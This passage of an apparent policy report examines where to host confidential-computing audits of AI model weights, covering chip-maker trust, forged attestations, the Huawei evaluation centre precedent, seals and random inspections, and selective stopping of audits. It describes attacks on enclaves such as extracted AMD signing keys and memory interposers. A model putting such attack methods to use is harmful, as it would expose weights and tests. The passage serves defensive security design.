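| Developer and chip maker | Only if they can redirect the auditor's messages | Tests, on the same condition | Yes |
| Auditor and chip maker | Only if they can redirect the developer's messages | Weights, on the same condition | Yes |
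| Developer and auditor | Yes, by agreeing on easy tests | Neither needs to, since each can hand over its own secrets | Yes |

A host that colludes with the developer or the auditor gains no new ability, only a partner with a motive to use the ability it already has. When the developer hosts the hardware, one party has both the motive and the opportunity. The same is true when the regulator hosts, because the host and the auditor are then one party. At a neutral site, the host and the developer or auditor would have to find each other and make a deal, and either side might refuse or report the offer.

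A developer that wanted the tests could make the deal without the host's management by bribing a technician who had administrator access, though the management would then want to catch them both.

A neutral host could also sell the tests to the developer and the weights to the regulator. A developer that hosts its own audit already has the weights, so it can steal only the tests, and a regulator that wrote the tests can steal only the weights. Moving the machine to a neutral site removes the original host's opportunity to steal, but it gives a new party access to both the weights and the tests.

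The last row is a reminder that no hosting arrangement protects the public from an auditor who wants to please the developer.

### Several models in one building

An escrow body would serve many developers, so a thief who broke into it might steal all their models. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing their weights from their own data centers in a given year. The chance of all five losing them in the same year is one in ten billion. If a shared site keeps usable copies of all five models and also has a 1 percent chance of a break-in, the chance of losing all five rises to about one in 100. The expected number of models stolen doubles, from one every 20 years to one every ten.

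Even the 1 percent may be too low, since a more valuable target attracts better-funded thieves. But a body that guards every major model could afford more security than most of its users could buy on their own.

The site doesn't have to keep usable copies of the models. If developers keep their keys and the body audits one model at a time, a thief who breaks in between audits would find only encrypted files, and one who breaks in during an audit would get only one model. This protects less well against a dishonest host, which could collect the models one by one over a year.

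Sharing a site can also reduce the number of copies of the model. If the ten regulators in the earlier example all accepted results from one neutral site, the chance of a theft in a given year would fall from nearly 10 percent to 1 percent. This may be the best security argument for escrow, but it depends on ten governments agreeing to trust the same site.

### Why no site is neutral about the chip

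Wherever the machine is located, its attestation relies on a certificate from the chip maker. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports about any software without having the chip. Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could therefore vouch for an enclave in Geneva that didn't exist. So could a thief with the company's certifying keys, or a government that ordered the company to use them. To cheat without the host's help, a chip maker would also need to intercept the parties' messages, which a government might be able to do.

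All three companies are American. A European regulator could insist on a Swiss site with Swiss guards and still depend on firms that answer to US courts. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers based in one country is probably unacceptable for agreements between rival states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* doubts that states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. AMD and NVIDIA also have financial ties to Anthropic, as two of the seven suppliers buying its stock. NVIDIA's share is $10 billion.

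Trask and colleagues accept that everyone must trust the chip maker's closed, built-in software, but point out that every customer gets the same software, so the operator of a machine can't use it to target one victim. This is reassuring about the host, but the maker could still misuse its certifying keys without changing that software.

One proposed answer is to run the same audit on several makers' chips, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, and to accept the score only if all the attestations agree. Suppose each of three designs independently has a 10 percent chance of being secretly broken. A cheat could pass off a false score only if all three were broken, which has a 0.1 percent chance. A thief could steal the weights if at least one were broken, which has about a 27 percent chance. With a single design, both chances would be 10 percent. Using more designs therefore protects the regulator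 better but puts the developer and the auditor at greater risk.

The designs aren't really independent, either. The TEE.fail attack exploited the same weakness in Intel's and AMD's memory encryption, and most large audits would use NVIDIA's GPUs regardless of the processor.

Another answer is to publish the chip's design. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as projects that produce open designs for security chips, and some of this work is already in products such as Chromebooks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists carefully vetted, open-source designs for enclave hardware among the things that still need work. It also calls for a way to scan a finished chip and check it against its published design, because a factory could build something else. That check may be very hard. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites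 researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements mixed into its silicon. The change was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

The draft concludes that rival states should each bring machines they trust themselves, rather than keep looking for a chip they both trust. Both sets would run the same calculation, and the parties would compare the outputs. Each side would also see an exact copy of everything the other's machines sent out, so a machine built to leak secrets could not do so privately. In an audit, both sides' machines would hold the secrets, so security would depend on controlling the room and its cables instead of trusting the chip maker's certificate. Baker and colleagues similarly call for small clusters that the parties can physically secure together. A neutral body might be well placed to run such a room, but neither design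 has had a full-scale trial.

### Britain's Huawei center

The two sides can share control of a site, as Britain did with Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security flaws in Huawei's products before and after British networks started using them. Huawei owned and funded the center and employed its staff, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, vetted the staff.

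The UK's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) quotes the parliamentary committee's objection that "self-policing" was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to look as if it did. The committee had at first assumed that GCHQ ran the center, and it recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

A UK government review kept the staff of Huawei's cyber security evaluation centre on the company's payroll. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, explained that employees could see all of the company's code and talk to its engineers, while Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. The review strengthened outside control in other ways. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff, and a new oversight board would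 have a GCHQ chair and a Huawei deputy. Independent auditors would check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

Darroch's argument also applies to AI audits. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI could not read some of Google's code. Inspectors paid by the developer, but with outside vetting and an outside board, might be able to read it.

Huawei owned the center, but the center still reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators in 2018. At first, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied, and its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* concluded that the center had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 the board gave only "limited" assurance, and its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* described "serious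 and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. Officials blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

The center also struggled to confirm that the code its inspectors had read was the code running in British networks, a problem familiar from enclaves. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was too disorderly for the inspectors to be sure. By the end of 2020, ten years after the center opened, Huawei had met the requirement to show a match for eight product versions.

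A company can own the building, pay the inspectors and still receive damaging public reports, as Huawei did in Britain. But Huawei had a strong reason to tolerate the reports, because it wanted to keep selling there, and an intelligence agency was watching the center closely. A nonprofit auditor would have much less leverage over a large AI developer.

Ownership still mattered in smaller ways. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei was late in renewing the letter that let the center's director manage its money and staff. Six of the nine hardware deliveries the center requested in 2020 were late, though the board found this did no harm. A contractual matter limited officials' freedom to choose which products the center examined, and the board objected. US sanctions on Huawei also reduced the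 center's output until Huawei and British officials moved it into a separate company, which Huawei still owned.

When the center moved in 2018, British security teams approved the new premises, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved them to hold all of its source code. Approval from both sides is close to what an AI developer and an auditor would need for a shared site. But the yearly audit covered budgets, hiring, planning and reporting, and its terms excluded physical access to the center and access to its computers. The audit could have found pressure from headquarters on the inspectors, but it wasn't designed to detect tampering with a machine.

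## Can checks on the machine and the building replace trust in the host?

The three positions disagree mainly about how well anyone can check a host. If an auditor could confirm that nobody had tampered with a server in the developer's data center, the audit might as well take place there, since the weights are already there. A developer that could confirm the same about a server in a government building would lose most of its objection to using the regulator's facility. People who favor a neutral site tend to doubt that either check is good enough, so they want a host with no stake in the result.

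Some of these checks can be done remotely, by establishing which machine signed the attestation and who owns it, but others require people on site.

### Which machine, and whose

An ordinary attestation shows that a genuine chip is running certain software, but not where the chip is. The engineer's post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so the engineer could run it on a server in a basement and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data center. The location matters because whoever owns a server can copy its attestation key and sign forged reports.

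The simplest remedy is a list of approved chips. The certificate that accompanies an Intel attestation contains a number unique to the machine. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to look up that number in a public registry of Google's own machines. Google added the registry after the engineer wrote. A match returns the machine's region, such as us-central1, and the date when Google last provisioned its certificates. A second check ties the attestation to one customer's virtual machine, so nobody can substitute an attestation from another virtual machine.

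Meta built a service that uses AI to summarize WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. Its white paper quotes a definition of an enclave that shuts out "the infrastructure owner, or anyone else with physical access to the hardware." Chip makers don't promise that much, and Meta is the infrastructure owner. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses, with Meta's own staff included among the possible attackers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. The reviewers did not attempt any physical attacks.

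One of the eight was that the WhatsApp app accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD chip. Researchers had extracted signing keys from some AMD chips, the keys were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. Without opening any of Meta's servers, a Meta engineer could have downloaded one of these keys, set up an ordinary computer inside Meta's network and read the messages of users whose phones accepted it as an enclave.

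Hess and colleagues recommended that the app accept only listed chips. They said it must read the chip's identity from AMD's certificate, because the number in the attestation report isn't enough. Someone with a stolen key can presumably write any number there. They also advised against an alternative AMD key that isn't tied to one chip, because a dishonest insider could extract that key from a single unlisted machine and use it to impersonate the listed ones.

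Meta responded by recording each machine's identity when it first joins the service and watching for later changes. It also adds a fingerprint of every chip certificate in use to a public log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Meta considers this sufficient. Hess and colleagues marked the problem as only partially resolved, because outsiders can see which chips Meta has listed but can't confirm that they are intact. The log makes it risky for Meta to use a chip whose key is already public, since anyone could spot the chip there.

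Some of the other flaws needed no stolen key. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes two ways the host could have run its own code inside the enclave while the attestation stayed valid. In one, the enclave loaded a settings file after the chip had finished measuring the software, and the host could use that file to start a malicious program. In the other, the host could supply a false description of the machine's hardware that gave an imaginary device access to the enclave's memory. Meta fixed both, but they show that an auditor who checks a measurement also has to know what the host can supply afterward.

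### Proving that a machine is in a particular data center

A registry entry links a chip to a company, while *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link a running enclave to a particular server. The method uses a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records the software a computer starts with and can sign that record. The data center's owner certifies the TPM. The enclave puts a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key in its own attestation, and a verifier sends fresh random numbers to the enclave and the TPM and compares their records. If someone runs the enclave in a basement and relays the TPM's answers from a real data center, the records won't match. A prototype works on Intel machines in Google's cloud, but AMD's attestation currently lacks some of the measurements the comparison needs.

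Intel is working on a standard format for ownership statements that any hosting company could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), describes a signed statement that a machine with a certain identity belongs to a named owner. The signer is the owner, a cloud company or whoever manages the machines, rather than Intel. The statement has an expiry date, which matters because the format has no built-in way to revoke it. Intel's tool defaults to five years, but the draft recommends shorter periods.

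The draft also allows someone other than the owner to sign the statement. In an audit, the auditor could inspect the developer's server and then sign a statement that expires in a few days. The parties would have to agree that the signature also covers the inspection, since the format is only for stating ownership.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, keeps a public registry that matches the identities of Intel and AMD machines to the buildings where they run, according to zkVerify (2025), a member. Several members check and sign each entry, and nobody can alter an entry alone.

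| Check | Who vouches for the machine | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Google | The chip belongs to a Google machine in a given region |
| Meta's published identities | Meta, in a log that Cloudflare keeps | The chip is one that Meta has listed |
| TPM comparison | The data center's owner | The enclave and the certified TPM are on the same server |
| Intel's ownership statement | The owner or another signer | The machine belongs to a named owner |
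| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several member companies | Members have matched the machine to a building |

None of these checks would reveal a circuit board under a memory module, so the host of an approved machine could pass them all honestly and then attack the machine. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" and relies on its owner's concern for its reputation. *Mind the Gap*, a post from Flashbots, where most of them work, likewise describes proof of cloud as "not about removing trust in cloud providers" but about finding out which provider one is trusting.

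The value of remote checks therefore depends on who the host is. If the host is neutral, the checks are very useful because the developer and the auditor can both confirm that the enclave is in the host's building and not in the other side's laboratory. If the developer or the regulator is the host, the checks only confirm what everyone already knows, that an interested party has the machine.

These checks also protect nobody unless someone carries them out. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes incidents that November at two companies that sell AI services running in enclaves. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. At NEAR AI, the enclave was working, but an attacker got in through a flaw in the software inside it. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every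 NEAR AI software image since July and recorded that the relevant controls had no password, but it missed the two steps the attacker used. An audit should be easier to check than a public service, since it runs for a short time on agreed software and both sides have a strong reason to look.

### Locks, seals and people in the room

A host can't be kept out of its own building, but it can agree to joint custody, in which no party can reach the server unless the others are present or get an alert. In an appendix to the WhatsApp audit, Hess and colleagues describe much of what this would require, as protection against Meta's own staff.

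1. Security staff and outside reviewers inspect new hardware when it arrives. Security staff watch the installation, lock the server in an enclosure and attach numbered seals.
2. An internal authority gives the server a certificate that names its chip. The certificate's secret key stays in working memory and never goes onto a disk.
3. A switch cuts the power if anyone opens the enclosure, which erases that key.
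4. If the server needs a new certificate, the company investigates why, and outsiders check the enclosure and reseal it.
5. The server's certificate lasts about a day and each enclave's certificate about an hour, so a stolen key soon becomes useless.

With the second and third steps in place, an attacker would need the certificate's key as well as a copied attestation key, because a verifier would demand both. The attestation key is built into the chip and survives a power cut, but the certificate's key is erased. Technicians normally have to switch off a server to change its memory modules, so fitting an interposer would probably erase the certificate's key even if the attacker got around the switch on the door.

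In this plan, Meta runs the authority that issues certificates, and only its security staff know the numbers on the seals. A dishonest host with those powers could open the enclosure, install a device, issue a new certificate and attach new seals. In an audit, the party that doesn't own the building would therefore have to issue the certificates, or at least co-sign them, and bring its own seals.

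Seals have a poor record against skilled attackers. A team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested well over a hundred kinds from the 1990s onward, including some used to guard nuclear material. One practiced person with ordinary tools could defeat nearly all of them, usually in minutes. Inspectors caught more tampering when they knew what a defeated seal looked like, but few had that training. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a locked enclosure around a GPU server.

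Designers of stricter schemes therefore treat seals as a supplement. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a scheme in which rival states each bring machines they trust, so that they can check compliance with an AI agreement without a chip they both trust. Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely soon, "if ever", unless somebody guards the hardware. The scheme calls for continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch, the cabling, the perimeter, and radio or sound signals from the servers. Cameras can do part of this, but only if the video goes directly to the other side.

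For an audit, inspectors could stay with the machine. Guarding a large data center all year would be expensive, but an audit may need only one server for a day. Two inspectors from each side on each of three eight-hour shifts would make 12 person-shifts, which would cost little compared with a leading model. Unlike a registry, inspectors could prevent someone from fitting a device during the run. They would need to recognize tampering and to stay from the first inspection until the enclave has erased its keys, because the TEE.fail attack took only about 15 minutes.

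Joint custody doesn't undo anything that happened before it began. A host could copy a server's attestation key a month earlier, remove the equipment used to copy it, and present a machine with nothing wrong inside. On Intel machines, a possible remedy is a factory reset, which the engineer's post explains gives the machine a new identity. Reports forged under the old identity would then fail a check against a new ownership statement. The parties could perform the reset together just before the audit and stay with the machine afterward. Nobody appears to have tried this in an audit. It may not work on AMD machines, because according to Hess and colleagues, an attacker who compromises the start-up code of the chip's security processor may also get the signing keys for all its future updates.

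The hard part of joint custody may be getting the host's permission. A developer's data center also holds other customers' data, and a regulator that runs classified tests can't easily let the developer's engineers watch. A neutral host has less to keep confidential from either side, so joint custody is easiest to arrange there, although that is also where the parties need it least.

### Wiping or destroying the memory afterward

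After the run, each side wants to be sure none of its secrets remain in the building. The enclave erases its keys when it shuts down, but the parties may not want to rely on the chip to do this, and some GPUs hold data in readable form.

Cankaya describes a way to check that a computer's memory has been wiped. The inspector fills all of it with random data that the machine can't compress, then requests randomly chosen pieces and times the responses. If the machine has kept a secret file, it has no room for some of the random data and must fetch it from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading from ordinary memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, compared with one or two microseconds from another server's memory and several microseconds from a very fast solid-state drive. Wiping the memory of a large group of AI servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives hours. Experiments are at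 an early stage, and drives contain spare capacity that may be impossible to erase.

For a single audit, removing the drives and memory modules and shredding them in front of both sides would be simpler. Destroying an H100's memory means destroying the whole GPU, so the parties may prefer to wipe the memory. Neither method can undo any copying that happened during the run, so the room still has to be guarded.

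### Opening machines at random

If nobody has guarded the machines since they arrived, inspectors can open some of them. They don't have to open all of them to make cheating risky. Suppose a host has 20 servers and has altered 5, and the other side picks 8 at random and takes them apart. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 servers from 20, and 6,435 of them include only the 15 unaltered ones. The chance of finding at least one altered server is therefore

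1 − C(15,8)/C(20,8) = 1 − 6,435/125,970 ≈ 95 percent.

Cankaya uses a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of altered machines and *n* is the number that inspectors check. It suits large fleets, where removing a few machines hardly changes the proportions. Here it would give 90 percent, because it doesn't account for inspectors never opening the same server twice.

The 95 percent chance of detection applies if the host alters five servers, but an audit needs only one, so a dishonest host would have no reason to alter that many. Inspectors would find a single altered server only 40 percent of the time. If the host could then choose which server ran the audit, it would succeed the other 60 percent of the time. The parties can prevent this by also drawing the audit server at random from the 12 that nobody opened.

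| Servers altered | Chance that inspectors find at least one | Chance that they find none and the audit runs on an altered server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 65% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 81% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 95% | 2.1% |

With the second draw, the host's chance of success never exceeds about 6 percent, but it might still cheat if it has little to lose. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. By this rule, the host's best option is to alter one server, which carries a 40 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of success. A penalty greater than an eighth of what the host would gain by succeeding would be enough to deter it.

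The method works only if the host made the alteration before the draw and inspectors can see it. The parties therefore have to guard the chosen server from the draw onward. A trained inspector can find an interposer, which is a separate circuit board, but a key that the host has already copied leaves nothing to see, and a change inside a chip may be invisible too. Inspectors may also damage what they open, so the host has to accept losing some expensive servers or agree on which parts the inspectors may take apart.

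The parties also need to decide in advance what counts as proof of cheating. Cankaya notes that a mismatch doesn't by itself show whether a cheat or a stray error caused it. A broken seal is also ambiguous, since a technician might have broken it by accident. A host that can always blame an accident has much less reason to fear exposure, but the arrangement won't last long if every accident counts as fraud.

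### Who supplies the equipment in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. They want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead or its plutonium, but the country that owns it won't reveal the design, and any detector that can confirm this also collects secret data. The inspectors have to trust that the device reports accurately, and the owner has to trust that it leaks nothing. Engineers responded with the information barrier, a detector and a simple computer in a closed box that outputs only a yes or a no. Cankaya cites two examples, CIVET, which ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS, which used custom hardware that could perform only one comparison.

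That left the question of who should supply the box. If the inspectors bring it, the host may fear that it hides a memory or transmitter. If the host builds it, the inspectors may fear that it is rigged to always show a green light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on verifying material from dismantled weapons under the Trilateral Initiative, which leaned toward having the host supply the equipment. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, working with American laboratories, developed a prototype that grew out of the initiative. To reassure inspectors, the prototype had an open mode that displayed the full readings from unclassified material. In its closed mode, used for secret items, it showed only colored lights.

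Britain and Norway, which began working together on warhead verification in 2007, tried designing the measuring device jointly. They kept it simple and cheap enough for both sides to understand every part and build their own copies. With identical copies, inspectors can choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle, but the one used on the secret item stays behind.

An audit can borrow some of this. Before the secret run, the parties could test the server in the open with a public model and public questions whose score they already know. That would catch a crude fake, though a rigged server could work correctly until the real weights were loaded. The parties could also choose at random between copies, as with the 20 servers. But they can't rely on a device that both sides fully understand, because a GPU server is far more complicated than a radiation detector.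 Cankaya concludes that in three decades of arms-control research, nobody built a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than an extremely minimal chip.

### A design that needs no shared trust in a chip

Cankaya's own design starts from that failure and is meant for a treaty under which one state must show another what its data centers have been computing. The only parts both sides must trust are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

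1. Taps on the cables leaving a group of AI servers produce hashes of all the traffic. The other side receives the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the other side picks some hashes at random. The owner must supply the data behind them in a closed room inside its own data center.
3. At least three small clusters of computers in the room receive the same data. The owner trusts one, the other side trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. Each repeats the computation and checks it against the rules.
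4. The clusters compare their answers, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Both sides see exactly what leaves.

The shared parts are optical. A splitter, made by fusing strands of glass, sends the same light to two places, so one side can watch everything the other side's computer sends. One-way links keep data from flowing back. Because a computer might hide a message in the timing or color of its light, the owner receives the signal and resends it with its own equipment. Another splitter then lets the other side confirm that the content hasn't changed.

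The clusters have to get identical answers, which is hard for AI because computers round off numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can change the result slightly. So the owner must record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has reproduced such calculations exactly for one small model, with software that wasn't built for speed.

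A fast computer can do the heavy work even if the side using it doesn't fully trust it. A second, very simple device sends it the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer, then compares the two answers itself. The fast computer can't fake a match with an answer it has never received.

The design is still a working draft, and Cankaya lists many gaps, including how to install the equipment securely and how to supply the closed room with power without creating a path for leaks. A computer can also leak one bit through each deliberate disagreement, so the parties have to limit the number of disagreements.

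### Whether the enclave is still worth having

An audit could use just the closed room, without the cable taps, because the parties already know which computation they want to run. The developer's and the auditor's computers would both run the tests on the model and compare scores, so nobody would have to rely on attestation from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The room could even be in the developer's building, because both sides would guard it.

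In that sense the design makes the enclave unnecessary, but security then depends on the room. The auditor's computer would hold the weights in readable form, and the developer's would hold the tests. If either computer left the building with its memory intact, or someone smuggled in a transmitter, the secrets would be exposed. Cankaya warns that in the closed room "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential." A few bits wouldn't reveal much of a model that fills a terabyte, but the warning shows how tightly the room has to be controlled. With an enclave, someone who briefly got past the guards would still have to break the chip's protections.

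The parties could also combine the two by putting an enclave inside the guarded room, with only a small loss of speed. The chip would protect the secrets from software and from short lapses by the guards, and the guards would prevent the physical attacks that the chip maker doesn't claim to stop. Forged attestations would also be less of a threat, since both sides could see the machine they were sending their keys to. For most audits, this combination looks more practical than building matching clusters, and it protects against more attacks than an enclave guarded only by its host. Rival states might still refuse it, because the chip could contain a flaw that its maker's government knows about.

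A realistic trial would do more than further argument to settle the question. A skilled team could play the dishonest host, practice on identical servers for a few months, and then try to steal a planted key or change a score during mock audits. The organizers would compare three setups for the enclave, one with only remote checks, one with seals and cameras, and one with inspectors in the room. They would need many attempts, because 30 failed attacks in a row would still be consistent with a success rate of nearly 10 percent. The trial should use the large GPU servers a real audit needs, and some should arrive with keys the team has already copied.

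If the team regularly got past the inspectors as well as the seals, the case for a host with no stake in the result would be much stronger. If it got past the seals and cameras but not the inspectors, either the developer or the regulator could host an audit safely, as long as it let the other side's people stay with the machine.

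## Who can stop or withhold an audit, and how rules can limit that

Inspectors in the room can prevent someone from attaching a device to the server, but neither they nor the enclave can make the host keep the server running. Chip makers designed enclaves to keep data secret and show which software is running, and they never promised that a computation would finish.

A cloud company has to be able to take its machines back from a customer whose program hangs, so AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP guarantees that the hypervisor can end a virtual machine at any time without its cooperation, and promises no minimum running time. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) makes the same point about every confidential virtual machine with an untrusted hypervisor, because the hypervisor decides when each one gets processor time. A host can also use that control to slow an audit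 until it misses its deadline.

Google and Intel reviewed TDX together in 2025. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, explain that availability is not one of TDX's security objectives, since the host can deny it resources. For GPUs, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, likewise exclude attacks in which the hypervisor disconnects the network or the GPU's power. They add that resetting the GPU destroys its encryption keys, so an interruption shouldn't expose the weights or the tests. But the interruption also erases any results the enclave hasn't sent, and the audit usually has to start again.

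### Who can stop an audit

| Way to stop the audit | Who can do it | What the choice of host changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power or network, or withhold processor time | Host | Gives this power to the developer, the regulator or a neutral body |
| Shut down the enclave | Launcher | Nothing, unless the host is also the launcher |
| Withhold the key to the weights | Developer | Nothing |
| Withhold the tests | Auditor | Nothing |
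| Revoke or downgrade the chip's certificate | Chip maker | Nothing |
| Seize the machine or forbid the run | Government | Determines which government |

Under the procedure Trask and colleagues used for the Gemini pilot, either party can also block the audit without access to the machine by refusing to approve the code.

A chip maker can stop an audit without meaning to. Swidowski and colleagues explain that when Intel fixes a serious flaw, it can lower the security level shown in attestations from machines with older software. If the developer's key server accepts only the highest level, it won't release the key until the host installs the update.

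A developer is sometimes right to refuse an audit. The review of TDX found a flaw, since fixed by Intel, that let a hypervisor fully compromise a confidential virtual machine. A developer that learned of the flaw the day before an audit would have been right to withhold its key. Rules against obstruction therefore have to allow honest refusals, for example by listing in advance which failed checks justify one.

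### Stopping only the audits that fail

A host that interrupts audits without knowing their results mostly causes delay. The greater danger is *selective stopping*, in which a party learns the result first and ends only the audits whose results it dislikes. *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (2024) formally defines this kind of cheating, in which the dishonest parties receive their results and then choose which honest parties get nothing. In an audit, a developer that saw the score first could forward it if the model passed and falsely report a power failure if the model failed.

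Trask and colleagues allow the parties to agree that only one of them will receive the audit's result. That party can then withhold bad news from the other.

Suppose that auditors begin 100 audits in a year, that 10 of the models would fail, and that accidents interrupt 3 percent of runs regardless of the score. The table shows the average record if the hosts are honest, if they stop every failing run, and if they stop only three of them.

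| | Honest hosts | Every failing run stopped | Three failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published passes | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Published failures | 9.7 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Missing results | 3.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| Failures as a share of published results | 10% | 0% | 7.2% |

If the hosts stop every failing run, the published results show a perfect safety record. The missing results give them away, because about 13 runs have disappeared when accidents would explain about three. If accidents are independent, the chance of 13 or more in 100 audits is

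P(X ≥ 13) = Σ C(100,*k*) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 13 to 100,

which is about 1 in 100,000. Investigators would still need the dates and places, since one power cut could interrupt a dozen audits in the same building.

Hosts who cheat more carefully are much harder to catch. If they stop only three failing runs, about six results are missing, and six or more would go missing by accident in about 8 percent of years. For a developer with one audit a year, the statistics are nearly useless, because one missing result can't show a pattern and could be among the 3 percent that go missing by accident.

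The calculation also depends on someone recording each audit before it starts. Without that record, the public would see 87 passes and not know that 13 other audits had begun. Similarly, when a company tests many private versions of a model and publishes only the best score, as one did on Chatbot Arena, the public can't see that other scores were withheld.

### What Cleve's result rules out

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that the parties cannot, in general, prevent selective stopping by choosing the order in which they exchange messages. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) considers two computers that distrust each other and want to agree on a random bit, 0 or 1, by exchanging messages.

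At every point in the exchange, each computer has a fallback, the bit it would announce if the other stopped responding. The two fallbacks are independent before any messages are sent, but they must agree by the end for the coin toss to succeed, so at some point a message must make agreement more likely. A dishonest computer can work out its own current bit before sending the next message, and quit if that bit is unfavorable. The honest computer then announces its fallback, which is less closely tied to the rejected bit than it would have been after that message, and this biases the outcome.

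Cleve describes 4*r* + 1 ways of cheating in an exchange of *r* rounds. In nearly all of them, the cheater behaves honestly for a while and then quits at a chosen moment. If two honest computers agree with probability ½ + *ε*, at least one of these cheats shifts the honest computer's odds by *ε*/(4*r* + 1) or more. When honest computers always agree, *ε* is ½, so with ten rounds the minimum shift is 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points. Adding rounds reduces this minimum but never eliminates it, and a particular scheme may be much easier to bias.

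The proof also covers larger groups, because the participants can be split into two halves, each treated as a single computer. Beimel, Omri and Orlov state in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the limit applies whenever at least half the parties may be malicious. With an honest majority, the problem can be solved to a very close approximation. A developer and an auditor are only two parties, so a single cheat makes up half the group.

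A method that guaranteed fairness for every computation would have to work for a coin toss, which is about the simplest result two parties could want to learn together. Cleve's theorem means that the parties need something besides messages to guarantee fairness, such as an honest majority, a trusted clock, a public record or a penalty for quitting. It doesn't imply that every audit is easy to manipulate.

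Pass, Shi and Tramèr note in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that Cleve's limit on fairness still applies if the enclaves have no trusted clock. The paper describes how to achieve fairness when both parties have an enclave with a trusted clock.

1. The two enclaves exchange both parties' inputs over an encrypted channel, and each computes the result.
2. Neither enclave shows the result to its owner yet. Each promises to release it at a time that is initially absurdly far away.
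3. The enclaves take turns sending acknowledgments. Each one halves the time that the receiving enclave will wait.
4. If one owner cuts the connection, its own enclave still makes it wait. If that owner learns the result by round *r*, the other learns it by round 2*r*.

This would work for an audit in principle, but both enclaves would need the developer's weights and the auditor's tests. Each party would have to send its secrets to an enclave on the other's side, where the other could physically attack the hardware.

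Pass and colleagues prove that when only one party has a clocked enclave, fairness is again impossible in general, although some tasks become feasible, including the coin toss. The server's enclave sends the result to the other party in round 3 and shows it to the server's owner in round 4. The owner can block the message but has to decide before seeing the result.

An audit can use the same ordering. If the enclave sends the score to everyone else before the host can read it, a host that wants to block the score has to stop the audit without knowing what the score is. In the example of 100 audits, a host that stopped ten at random would hide only one failure on average, along with nine passes.

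### Releasing the result to everyone at once

In the simplest version of this remedy, the enclave encrypts the score separately for the developer, the auditor and the regulator, and sends all the copies at a fixed time. The host carries these messages and could still block some of them, so the enclave should also post the encrypted score to a public log. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) describes a design by Choudhuri and colleagues in which enclaves and a public ledger together provide complete fairness, even if most participants are dishonest. The ledger has to store the inputs, outputs and state, which the survey describes as a burden. For an audit, it would probably need to store only a few kilobytes of encrypted results.

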